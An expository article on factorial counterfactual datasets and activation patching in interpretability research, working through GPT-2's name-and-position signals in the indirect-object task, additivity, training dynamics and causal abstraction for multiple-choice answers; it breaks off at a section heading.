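# Factorial counterfactual datasets: working out what information a model component carries

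## Prompt factors, model components and patching

A factorial counterfactual dataset is a set of prompts for a language model in which a researcher varies several properties of a text and includes every combination. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, use such datasets to find out what information one part of a network passes on to the rest. They run the model on an altered prompt, record that part's activity, insert it while the model processes the unaltered prompt, and measure how much the output changes. If the two prompts differ in only one property, a change in the output means that the part carried information about that property and that the rest of the network used it. Because the dataset includes every combination, researchers can also work out whether two properties act separately or only together.

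### Tokens, heads and logits

A language model takes a text and scores every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. Most current models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) describes a transformer's computation as a series of additions to one vector per token. Each vector starts as a learned embedding of the token, and every layer adds to it. The running total at a token's position is called the residual stream.

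Attention heads and feed-forward blocks both add vectors to the residual stream. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. It computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current token. A feed-forward block (also called an MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model often used in this literature, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total. Researchers number heads by layer and then by head, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

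After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final token by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one number, the logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax exponentiates the logits and scales them into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, the logits are a sum too:

logits = contributions of all heads + contributions of all feed-forward blocks + contribution of the embedding

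The formula leaves out layer normalization, which rescales the vector by its own spread before each block. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that one can treat the rescaling as a constant factor for a fixed input. However, the factor changes when the input does.

A component is any part of the model whose output a researcher can record and replace, such as one attention head, one feed-forward block, or the whole residual stream at one layer and token.

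Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, supplied the example that much of the field still uses:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The natural next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject (S). John appears twice, so his first mention is labeled S1 and his second S2. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names, each one token long so that the words line up across sentences.

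The model's score on a sentence is its logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name (the indirect object) minus the logit of the competing name (the subject). Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the competing one. The model ranked the correct name higher in 99.3% of the sentences. It gave that name a probability of only 49% on average, with most of the remainder going to words that are neither name.

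In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference to other measures. Components that make every name more likely don't affect it, because they raise both logits equally. It also responds roughly linearly to what a component adds to the residual stream. Probability does not, since adding two to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting value. However, the logit difference also changes when the competing answer's logit falls, so a patch that only damages the model can look like one that switches its answer.

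### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two prompts. The researcher measures the output on the base prompt and takes the replacement activity from the counterfactual prompt, an altered version of the base. The steps below use the sentence above as the base prompt.

1. Write a counterfactual prompt, for instance "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which swaps the two names in the opening clause.
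2. Choose a component, say one attention head at the final token.
3. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save that head's output.
4. Run the model on the base prompt, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one and let all later layers compute from there.
5. Compare the logit difference, still "Mary" minus "John", with its value in the unpatched base run.

A patch transfers only what differs between the two prompts. Both sentences are in English, mention a store and call for a name, so a head that carries only those facts has the same output in both runs, and patching it has no effect. The choice of prompts therefore determines which information a patch can test. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activity from an Italian translation would locate components that deal with the language of the text, while activity from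 "The Louvre is in" would locate those that deal with the landmark. Ablation, an older technique that deletes a component's output altogether, cannot separate language from landmark because it removes both at once.

A patch can go from an intact prompt into a corrupted one or the reverse, and the two directions can give different results.

It takes less work to train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier that predicts some property of the prompt from a component's recorded activity. A probe might predict from a head's output whether the subject's name came first or second in the opening clause. High accuracy would show that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, counts this disconnect between probe and model among probing's main limitations. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers,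 or the probe may be relying on something that merely correlates with the property.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that a probe can recover information from activity that does not affect a model's answer, and can do poorly on activity that does. Huang and Chang trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of tiles much as a language model processes tokens, to count between one and ten black shapes. In the final layers, a linear probe could recover the count from a tile containing a shape more than 90% of the time, yet replacing the activity at such tiles did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the same kind of tile, but copying one such tile's activity from an image with two shapes into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. These results are enough to show that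 the mismatch can occur, but not how common it is, because the experiment covers only one small network and 20 sets of images.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related gap in a model that verifies facts truthfully or deceptively. The study split the model's activity into features and ranked them separately by their weight in a probe and by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Switching off features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output substantially more often than switching off the same number of features that ranked high only by probe weight.

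Patching a component may have no effect if a second component supplies the same information, so a null result does not rule out that the model uses the information the first one carries.

### Factors and their settings

A factor is a property of the prompt that the researcher varies on purpose, and its levels are the values it takes. Factors of interest in the example sentence include the subject's name (John or Mary) and whether it is the first or second of the two names in the opening clause. A crossed, or factorial, design includes every combination of levels.

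| | Subject's name: John (original) | Subject's name: Mary (inverted) |
|---|---|---|
| First mention in second place (original) | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to |
| First mention in first place (inverted) | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to |

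The top left cell is the base prompt. The bottom right prompt differs from it by only one word, but this edit inverts both the subject's name and the position of that name's first mention. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes Mary the subject, and Mary is mentioned before John. With only this counterfactual prompt, the two factors would be confounded, and a researcher could not tell whether a large effect came from the name, the position, or both. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about a nearly identical sentence, where this edit traces both the value and the position of the indirect object.

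Each factor in a counterfactual prompt can have one of three settings. The original setting keeps the value from the base prompt, so the factor cannot cause any change the patch produces. The randomized setting puts in an unrelated value. For example, in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to", the subject still comes second, but its name has no bearing on the choice between Mary and John. Patching from this prompt removes the name information, and the drop in logit difference shows how much the model relied on this component for it.

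The inverted setting switches the factor to the competing value, so the patch supplies evidence for the wrong answer. The logit difference may then fall below zero, meaning that "John" has the higher logit. Loss of information or general damage would normally only pull the difference towards zero, so a consistent reversal is much better evidence that the component carries the factor. Using both settings also tests whether the effect is linear across the three conditions, in which case the randomized result lies halfway between the original and inverted ones. Position has no randomized setting in this sentence because the opening clause has only two places. Wang and colleagues combined the available settings into six datasets when they studied four heads of GPT-2 small.

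### The two-factor formula

Suppose a researcher patches one component from each of the four prompts in the table, repeats this over many sentences and averages the logit difference in each cell. Code the position as A and the name as B, each +1 when original and −1 when inverted. The four cell means then obey

Y = m + aA + bB + cAB

Here Y is the mean logit difference, m is its overall level, a and b belong to the two factors taken singly, and c belongs to their combination. Writing Y(+,−) for the cell with original position and inverted name, and likewise for the others, the formula amounts to four equations:

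- Y(+,+) = m + a + b + c
- Y(+,−) = m + a − b − c
- Y(−,+) = m − a + b − c
- Y(−,−) = m − a − b + c

Adding all four cancels everything but m. To isolate another coefficient, add the equations in which it has a plus sign and subtract those in which it has a minus sign:

- m = [Y(+,+) + Y(+,−) + Y(−,+) + Y(−,−)] / 4
- a = [Y(+,+) + Y(+,−) − Y(−,+) − Y(−,−)] / 4
- b = [Y(+,+) − Y(+,−) + Y(−,+) − Y(−,−)] / 4
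- c = [Y(+,+) − Y(+,−) − Y(−,+) + Y(−,−)] / 4

The main effect of position is the average change in Y when position goes from inverted to original, and it equals 2a. The change is 2(a + c) when the name is at its original setting and 2(a − c) when the name is inverted. The coefficient c therefore measures the interaction, which is how much the effect of one factor depends on the other. Four coefficients always fit four cells exactly, so a good fit proves nothing. The claim that c is zero can be tested, but this requires enough sentences per cell to distinguish a small c from noise.

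In a first invented example the effects add up:

| | Name original | Name inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Position original | 3 | 1 |
| Position inverted | 0 | −2 |

The formulas give m = 0.5, a = 1.5, b = 1 and c = 0. Inverting the position causes a 3-point drop regardless of the name, and inverting the name causes a 2-point drop regardless of the position.

This kind of additivity depends on the scale used. If Mary and John were the only possible answers, the same four logit differences would correspond to probabilities for "Mary" of about 95%, 73%, 50% and 12%. Inverting the position would then lower the probability by 45 percentage points with the original name and by 61 with the inverted one, so switching from logit differences to probabilities introduces an interaction between position and name.

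The second invented table follows the pattern that logicians call exclusive-or:

| | Name original | Name inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Position original | 3 | −3 |
| Position inverted | −3 | 3 |

Now m, a and b are all zero and c = 3. Neither name nor position has any effect when averaged over the other, but together they determine the output. An ordinary component could produce this table by passing on only the order of the two names, with no information about who the subject is. In the four prompts above, the opening clause reads "Mary and John" when both factors are original or both are inverted, and "John and Mary" when only one is inverted, so the component's effect would appear as a pure interaction between the subject's name and its position. If the researcher had chosen name order as one of the factors, the same component would have shown a main effect. An interaction can therefore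 be a sign that the network uses different variables from the factors the researcher chose.

### Changing one factor at a time

The usual shortcut is to start from one base prompt and change a single factor at a time. That yields three of the four cells, Y(+,+), Y(−,+) and Y(+,−), which is one too few for four unknowns. The two differences it provides are

- Y(+,+) − Y(−,+) = 2(a + c)
- Y(+,+) − Y(+,−) = 2(b + c)

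and neither separates c from the rest. In the exclusive-or table both differences equal 6, so each factor seems to matter a great deal on its own. The three observed values 3, −3 and −3 fit the true coefficients (m = a = b = 0, c = 3). They fit a purely additive account (m = −3, a = b = 3, c = 0) equally well. Only the fourth cell tells the two apart: the additive account predicts −9 for it, and the actual value is 3. More sentences in the three cells would not help. In general the additive prediction for the missing cell is off by 4c.

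Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, measured how prompt factors interact, though they studied whole prompts and outputs rather than internal components. They crossed three output formats, three personas and three degrees of urgency, and ran all 27 combinations on 164 programming problems. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems with a plain prompt. Adding the separately measured effects of JSON output, an expert persona and moderate urgency gives a predicted 85.4% for the three together, but the model solved 73.2%. Testing one constraint at a time would have missed this 12.2-point shortfall. Because each effect was measured from the plain prompt, the shortfall combines the interactions between pairs of constraints with the three-way interaction. The two GPT-4.1 models in the study showed little interaction on average, so whether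 effects add up needs to be measured in each model.

Factorial experiments come from agriculture. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) set out principles for the field trials at Rothamsted, an English research station, and opposed the common advice to investigate only one question at a time. Fisher thought that experimenters often can't answer a single question until they investigate another. Fisher's book *The Design of Experiments* followed in 1935.

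### Three kinds of additivity

Researchers call quite different things additive, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Additivity over factors in the output is the property just described, that c = 0 when Y is the logit difference after a patch. Additivity over factors inside an activation means that the vector a component produces is the sum of a fixed part, a part that depends only on position, and a part that depends only on the name. Many interpretability methods assume something similar, treating an activation as a weighted sum of directions that each represent one concept. Barez and colleagues list evidence for this picture from probes and from experiments that steer a model along a single direction, but they also list a good number of counterexamples. Additivity over components means that patching two components together changes the output by the sum of the changes from patching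 each alone.

If the layers after the patch only multiplied by fixed numbers and added, an additive activation would guarantee an additive output, and the effects of parallel components would also add up. But in a transformer, softmax exponentiates, attention weights depend on products of two vectors, and layer normalization divides by the spread of the whole stream. Three invented networks illustrate the consequences. Each has two components, whose activities h₁ and h₂ the researcher copies from a counterfactual prompt with settings A and B.

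| Activities | Later layers compute | Factors add in the output? | Factors add inside the activations? | Components add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ holds A and B in separate directions; h₂ = A | the product of the two parts of h₁, plus h₂ | no (Y = AB + A) | yes | yes |
| h₁ = e^(A+B); h₂ = A | the logarithm of h₁, plus h₂ | yes (Y = 2A + B) | no | yes |
| h₁ = h₂ = A + B | the larger of h₁ and h₂ | yes (Y = A + B) | yes | no |

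In the last network, both activities equal 2 on the base prompt. Replacing one of them with −2 doesn't change the output, because the larger of the two is still 2, but replacing both lowers the output by 4. Together, the rows provide counterexamples to every implication from one kind of additivity to another. Even when the later layers are linear, an additive output does not imply an additive activation, because the activation may contain an AB part that those layers map to zero.

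Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how far the effects of replacing components can be from additive in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names in each counterfactual. Replacing the output of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as doing the task lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and replacing the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Replacing all 144 heads at once lowered it by 3.68, which is less than the sum of the two effects (6.19) and less than the effect of the 26 heads alone. This is consistent with the formula that writes the logits as a sum of contributions, because that formula adds up the components' outputs in a single run, and patching an early head changes the outputs of later heads.

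## Name and position signals in four attention heads of GPT-2

Wang and colleagues introduced the factorial approach in an appendix to their 2022 study of GPT-2 small. They had found four attention heads that steer the model away from the subject's name, and they wanted to know what information these heads pass on. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the heads could pass on the name itself, so that later layers avoid "John", or the position of its first mention, so that later layers avoid whichever name came second. Either signal leads to "Mary", so we can't tell from the model's answers to ordinary sentences which one it uses.

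### How the four heads affect the answer

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching. This variant of activation patching replaces only what one component passes directly to another, while all other attention heads keep their outputs from the base run. Three heads active at the final token (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) contributed most to the correct answer. These "name movers" attend strongly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name they attend to. To check this copying, Wang and colleagues multiplied the vectors of various names by each head's matrix and converted the results to logits. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

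A name mover would therefore output "John" as readily as "Mary" if it attended to that name, so the model's answer depends on what directs the name movers' attention. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query, a vector computed at the current token, with a key computed at each earlier token. Wang and colleagues used path patching into the name movers' queries to identify heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they replaced what these four heads pass to the queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They named the four "S-inhibition heads" because they normally inhibit attention to the subject. Like the name movers, the S-inhibition heads act at the final token, and on average they place about half of their own attention (0.51) on the second "John".

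### Three edits and six datasets

To separate name from position, Wang and colleagues combined three edits of the base prompt.

- Random names: new names replace Mary and John, and every mention of a name changes in the same way. This randomizes the name and keeps the position.
- Swap: the two names in the opening clause trade places. John is still the subject, but his first mention now comes first.
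- Replacement: the indirect object's name takes the place of the second "John". This is the one-word edit that inverts the name and the position together.

Inverting only the name requires combining the swap and the replacement. The swap moves Mary into second place, and the replacement makes her the subject, so the subject's first mention is in the same position as in the base prompt.

Three edits that can each be on or off give eight combinations, but only six different pairs of settings. Once the names are random, the swap and the replacement have the same effect, because each puts the subject in first place. Applying both returns it to second place.

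For each of the six datasets, Wang and colleagues copied the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads into the run on the base prompt and let every later component recompute. They chose this over path patching because the later heads affect one another, and some act as backups for the name movers. The score was still the base prompt's logit difference, here "Mary" minus "John". The table gives their mean scores, with an example sentence for each dataset.

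| Prompt that supplies the heads' output | Edits | Position | Name | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | none | original | original | 3.55 |
| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to | random names | original | randomized | 2.45 |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | swap and replacement | original | inverted | 1.77 |
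| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | swap | inverted | original | −0.99 |
| When Bob and Alice went to the store, Bob gave a drink to | random names and swap | inverted | randomized | −1.96 |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | replacement | inverted | inverted | −3.16 |

Inverting the position makes the model prefer the wrong name on average, even when the heads still carry the right subject's name. When only the name is inverted, the model still prefers the right name on average, with a score of 1.77. This is lower than the 2.45 with random names, so the heads do carry the name, since supplying the wrong one lowers the score more than removing the right one.

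Inverting both factors makes the model favor "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary". The name movers now attend to the first "John" and copy it, although the prompt is unchanged. Other routes from the prompt to the answer evidently contribute little to the choice between the two names.

The last row shows how much the one-word edit confounds name and position. The edit lowers the score by 6.71, and a researcher who thought it changed only the name would attribute the whole drop to the name. Averaged over the four cells without random names, inverting the name lowers the score by only about 2.0, and inverting the position lowers it by the other 4.7.

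### Testing the additive formula

Wang and colleagues summarized the six means in one formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 S_pos + 0.99 S_tok

S_pos is +1 when the position is original and −1 when it is inverted. S_tok is +1 when the name token is original, 0 when it is random and −1 when it is inverted. The reported mean error was 7% of the baseline score.

The coefficients follow from the table by least squares, which picks the values that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. Because the design is balanced, S_pos and S_tok are uncorrelated, and each coefficient can be worked out separately. One multiplies each cell mean by the factor's code, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the squared codes:

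- position: (3.55 + 2.45 + 1.77 + 0.99 + 1.96 + 3.16) / 6 = 13.88 / 6 = 2.31
- name: (3.55 − 1.77 − 0.99 + 3.16) / 4 = 3.95 / 4 = 0.99

The random-name cells are coded as zero, so they drop out of the second line. Position therefore has about 2.3 times the weight of the name.

The checks below do not appear in the paper. They are additional arithmetic on its six published means.

| S_pos | S_tok | Measured | Formula | Error | Error after adding 0.28 to the formula |
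|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3.55 | 3.30 | 0.25 | −0.03 |
| +1 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.31 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| +1 | −1 | 1.77 | 1.32 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.99 | −1.32 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| −1 | 0 | −1.96 | −2.31 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| −1 | −1 | −3.16 | −3.30 | 0.14 | −0.14 |

All six errors are positive and average 0.28, about 8% of the baseline, which is close to the published 7%. Their shared sign suggests that the formula is missing a constant, since it forces the score to be zero when the two signals cancel. Adding a constant of 0.28 cuts the mean error to about 3% of the baseline and leaves both coefficients unchanged, again because the design is balanced. Most of the error therefore doesn't come from how name and position combine. A likely source of the constant is the rest of the model, which still processes a sentence where John is the repeated name and may slightly favor "Mary" through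 other routes.

Whether the two factors interact is a separate matter. Applying the two-factor formula to the four cells without random names gives

c = (3.55 − 1.77 + 0.99 − 3.16) / 4 = −0.10

compared with 2.37 for position and 0.99 for name in the same four cells. Inverting the name costs 1.78 points when the position is original and 2.17 when it is inverted. Had Wang and colleagues changed only one factor at a time, an additive prediction for the doubly inverted cell would have been 1.77 − 0.99 − 3.55 = −2.77, and the measured value is −3.16. The shortcut would have worked tolerably well here, but only the fourth cell could show that.

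Random names also test whether the name's effect is linear. If it were, the random-name score would lie midway between the scores for the original and inverted names. With the original position, the measured score is 2.45, about 0.2 below the midpoint of 2.66. With the inverted position, it is −1.96, about 0.1 above the midpoint of −2.08. The deviations go in opposite directions, so they don't suggest a consistent curve. Wang and colleagues give no standard errors for the six means, so deviations of this size, and the interaction of −0.10, may just be noise.

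The effects of name and position on the mean logit difference are thus close to additive. The experiment replaced the complete outputs of all four heads at once, so it cannot show whether name and position occupy separate directions inside a head or whether some heads specialize in one of them.

### What "position" means

The S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the subject's first mention, but they attend mainly to the second. Some earlier component must therefore have written the position of the first "John" into the residual stream at the second. Wang and colleagues traced this to two groups of heads that act at the second mention. Duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first mention, and induction heads attend to the token just after it. Induction heads are common in language models, where they usually help continue a sequence that has appeared before.

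With the factorial prompts, patching these earlier heads' outputs from sentences with an altered position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching them from sentences with a different subject name in the same position produced less than 8% of that drop. The earlier heads therefore supply the position and almost nothing about the name. The S-inhibition heads presumably get the name directly from the second "John", which they attend to.

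But "position" could still mean several things, because swapping "Mary and John" to "John and Mary" changes four properties: how far John's first mention is from the start of the text, how far it is from his second mention, whether it comes before or after the other name, and whether it comes before or after the word "and". The six datasets don't separate these properties. Wang and colleagues ruled out the first property by patching from sentences that had longer openings but the same distance between the subject's two mentions. The logit difference was 3.56 before the patch and 3.57 after it. They expected most of the signal to be the distance between the two mentions, but left the question open.

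Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found a different answer in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, drawn from a large learned list. They deleted features one at a time from the output of GPT-2 small's layer 5, which contains an induction head, and found three whose deletion noticeably lowered the logit difference. All three were active on repeated names, but they differed in whether the earlier mention had come before or after "and".

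They then tested the idea by patching, without the autoencoder. They replaced the attention output of layers 5 and 6 at the subject's second mention with the output from counterfactual prompts. One set of these prompts had random names, extra text at the beginning and extra text between the two mentions of the subject, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". With this set, the model retained 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where setting the same outputs to zero counts as 0%. Another set changed only the word "and" to "alongside", and the model retained 43%.

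The extra text changed the distance between the mentions but had little effect on the signal, so distance does not explain it. The signal also cannot be a general record of which name came first, because replacing "and" with "alongside" weakens it without changing the order. All 15 of Wang and colleagues' templates join the two names with "and", so no analysis of their datasets could have separated the order of the names from their position relative to "and". The 43% that remains with "alongside" suggests that other cues also contribute, although Kissane and colleagues describe the signal as depending solely on "and".

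### A second fit on new sentences

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, repeated the patching experiment while building a benchmark for interpretability methods. They wrote a larger set of sentences, with 43 templates and 166 first names, patched the same four heads, and left out the random names. Their fit was

logit difference ≈ 0.048 + 2.005 S_pos + 0.768 S_tok

Position again outweighs name, now by a factor of 2.6. Both coefficients are smaller than in 2022, and the formula gives an unpatched score of 2.82 instead of 3.55. The constant is close to zero, so the 0.28 in the original data may be specific to those sentences. The constant may also differ because the benchmark keeps only examples that the model answers correctly on both the base prompt and its counterfactuals. The new formula has no interaction term, so it assumes additivity and cannot provide a second test of it.

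The benchmark's text also contains an error. It describes the replacement edit as inverting the name and keeping the position, and the combination of swap and replacement as inverting both, but the example sentences show the opposite. In the base prompt, Nick and John are at a car dealership and Nick offers someone a nail. The replacement makes John the subject instead of Nick. Since the opening clause names Nick first and John second, this edit inverts both the name and the position.

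Applying the mistaken labels to Wang and colleagues' four means would swap the coefficients for position (2.37) and the interaction (−0.10), and leave the coefficient for name at 0.99. The strongest main effect in the data would then look like an interaction. Mueller and colleagues obtained 2.005 for position, so their computation almost certainly used the right labels.

### Two groups of sentences behind one average

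The six means pool sentences in which the subject comes second ("Mary and John ... John") with sentences in which it comes first ("John and Mary ... John"). The average interaction can therefore be small even when the interaction in each group is large. For example, if c were +1 in one group and −1 in the other, and the groups were the same size, c would be zero in the pooled data.

There is evidence that GPT-2 small treats the two name orders differently. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that traces a circuit for a single prompt from a single run. For each attention head, the method looks for the parts of earlier components' outputs that the head needed in order to attend to a given token. Franco, Rohr and colleagues applied it to sentences with both name orders and 15 wordings, keeping those that the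 model answered correctly. They then grouped the resulting circuits by how many connections they shared.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell cleanly into two clusters, one for each name order, and the wording made no clear difference. Many connections appeared in both clusters, but the signals that reached name mover 9.9 at the final token pointed in roughly opposite directions in the two. When the subject came first, the model marked the other name as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 attended to the name with that mark. When the subject came second, the correct name was the first item, so head 9.9 could not use that mark and relied on more general cues about parallel or repeated structure.

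A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues regard them as suggestive only. The clusters, which do not depend on the descriptions, imply that the coefficient of 2.31 for position is an average over two mechanisms that share a name mover. The effect of inverting the position may well differ between the two mechanisms, and fitting the formula separately to each name order would show whether it does.

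The choice of which sentences to pool also depends on the model. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits clustered by wording instead of name order.

### A second mention of the indirect object

In all six datasets, the prompt repeats exactly one name. Wang and colleagues described the circuit's algorithm as listing the names, removing the repeated ones and outputting what remains. This leaves no name to output when both names occur twice. They used this to construct harder prompts by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the gift.

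The extra mention of Mary lowered the mean logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23. The model ranked John above Mary in 23.4% of sentences, up from 0.7%. When the additional sentence mentioned John instead, so that the subject's name occurred three times, the logit difference was 3.64 and the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the change.

So repetition matters, as the circuit predicts. But the model still preferred the right name in about three quarters of the cases, even though the algorithm as stated gives no basis for choosing. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) extends the prediction to prompts that mention Mary three times and John twice. If the circuit suppresses the name that occurs most often, it should answer "John".

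The effect of a second mention also depends on where it appears. In a 2026 comparison of 128 matched pairs of prompts, John and Mary went either to "Mary Park" or to a park with a neutral name such as "Cedar Park" in the opening clause. The extra "Mary" lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average and the share of correct choices from 95.4% to 94.5%. The duplicate-token heads attended from the park's name back to the first "Mary" about as strongly as they do for a repeated subject, but the S-inhibition heads still attended mostly to the second "John".

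Detecting a repeated name and suppressing it are therefore separate steps, and suppression depends on where the S-inhibition heads attend. In Wang and colleagues' harder prompts, these heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". One plausible reason is that Mary is the subject of her own sentence in those prompts, but part of a place name in "Mary Park". Neither experiment included patching the heads to test this. The formula with S_pos and S_tok doesn't cover such prompts because it has no term for a second repeated name.

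### The same task during training

All the coefficients so far come from a fully trained model. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) follows the same task through training, using released checkpoints of the Pythia models. For a period early in training, the models tend to rank the repeated name above the correct one. Pythia-160M's accuracy was lowest at step 2,000 of 143,000, when it chose correctly between the two names only 32% of the time, although it was getting better at predicting text in general throughout this period.

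In layers 3 to 5, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the subject's second mention with its value from a prompt that has a third name there ("Mary and John ... Alice gave a drink to").

| Pythia-160M | Before the patch | After the patch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low point (step 2,000) | −0.753 | +0.200 | +0.953 |
| End of training | +3.790 | −0.333 | −4.123 |

The same intervention helps the early model and severely harms the finished one. The effect also changes sign during training in OLMo-1B, a model from a different family.

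Dahiya and Blondin propose that the early failure occurs because two computations develop at different times. At the low point, a group of heads already copies the repeated name to the output, while the head that will later suppress it is almost inactive. That head gives the second mention 0.9% of its attention at the low point, 85% a thousand steps later and 93% at the end of training. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced only this head's parameters in the early model with their final values, the logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849. This closed about a third of the gap to the finished model, so the head's late development explains a good part of the early failure but not all of it.

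*Detection Without Suppression*, a workshop abstract on the same reversal, reports results from linear probes on the model's activity at the second mention of the name. During the phase of wrong answers, a probe detected with 99% accuracy whether the name was a repetition, while the model's accuracy on the task was 41%. A probe reached roughly 89% even on a model with random parameters. The information was available long before the model used it to suppress the repeated name.

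The patch in this experiment does not separate name from position. Dahiya and Blondin also replaced the activity at the second mention with a random vector of the same length, and the changes were nearly identical, +0.920 at the low point and −4.126 at the end. The patch therefore works by destroying the original activity rather than by bringing in anything specific from the other prompt. Finding out whether the name signal, the position signal or both changed their effect during training would require running the six datasets at successive checkpoints.

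## Answer position and answer letter in multiple-choice questions

Only two answers mattered in the sentences about Mary and John, so Wang and colleagues could measure a patch's effect by how far it moved a score between them. A multiple-choice question can have many more answers if the researcher also varies the letters that label the options. The researcher can then write prompts for which each hypothesis about a component predicts a different answer, and check which answer appears after the patch. Mueller and colleagues included such a test in their benchmark. They hypothesized that a language model first finds the position of the right option in the list and then looks up the letter printed there.

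Each question states the fact it asks about, so a model needs no outside knowledge. For example, one prompt states that salmon meat is pink, asks what color salmon meat is, and lists "A. gray", "B. black", "C. white" and "D. pink". The correct next token is "D". Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion) answered all the test questions correctly, and Llama-3.1 (8 billion) answered 92% correctly. GPT-2 small answered only 6% correctly, so this case covers only the three newer models.

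### A causal model with two steps

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, together with a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from the values of the others. The model for multiple-choice questions takes the text of the prompt as input and has two further variables:

- Position = the place of the right option in the list (1, 2, 3 or 4)
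- Letter = the letter printed at that place in the text, which is also the output

For the salmon question, Position is 4 and Letter is D. The mechanism for Position is a lookup table that assigns the correct number to each prompt, so the causal model doesn't describe how a network determines that pink is the right color. The hypothesis is only that the network holds the position as an intermediate result and uses it to retrieve the letter. A network could give the same answers without this step, for example by passing the letter directly from the matching option to the final token.

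Intervening on a variable means overriding its mechanism with a fixed value. If we set Position to 2 in the salmon question, the output becomes B, because the mechanism for Letter still uses the original list. In an interchange intervention, we run the causal model on a counterfactual prompt, record the variable's value, and then run the causal model on the base prompt with the variable fixed at that value.

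The matching intervention on the network is activation patching, and Geiger and colleagues propose using the two terms as synonyms. The researcher patches the part of the network's activity that supposedly holds Position. If it does hold Position, the network and the causal model should give the same answer. When they agree under every matched intervention, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that it leaves out detail but still gets the interventions' effects right.

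Geiger and colleagues illustrate an exact match with a small network whose weights they set by hand. Its input is two pairs of shapes, and it answers "true" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. The causal model has one variable for whether the first pair is equal and another for whether the second pair is. The base input triangle, triangle, triangle, square gives "false" because only the first pair is equal. The counterfactual input square, triangle, triangle, triangle also gives "false", because only the second pair is equal. Copying the first pair's value from the counterfactual into the base makes both pairs count as unequal, so the causal model answers "true". Copying the activity of the corresponding neurons makes the network answer "true" as well. The network can't be repeating its response to either input, since both responses were "false".

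### Scoring an imperfect match

Trained networks rarely match a causal model exactly. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often they do:

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[ H with X set to X(c), run on b = N with Π set to Π(c), run on b ]

The sum runs over n pairs of a base prompt b and a counterfactual prompt c. H is the causal model, X is one of its variables, N is the network, and Π is the part of the network's activity that is supposed to hold X. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 otherwise. If every counterfactual is identical to its base, the interventions change nothing, and IIA is the share of prompts on which the network and the causal model give the same answer.

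Each score applies to one variable, so Letter can score high while Position scores low. In that case, the network would contain the answer somewhere but might not have computed it from a position.

### Which pairs are informative

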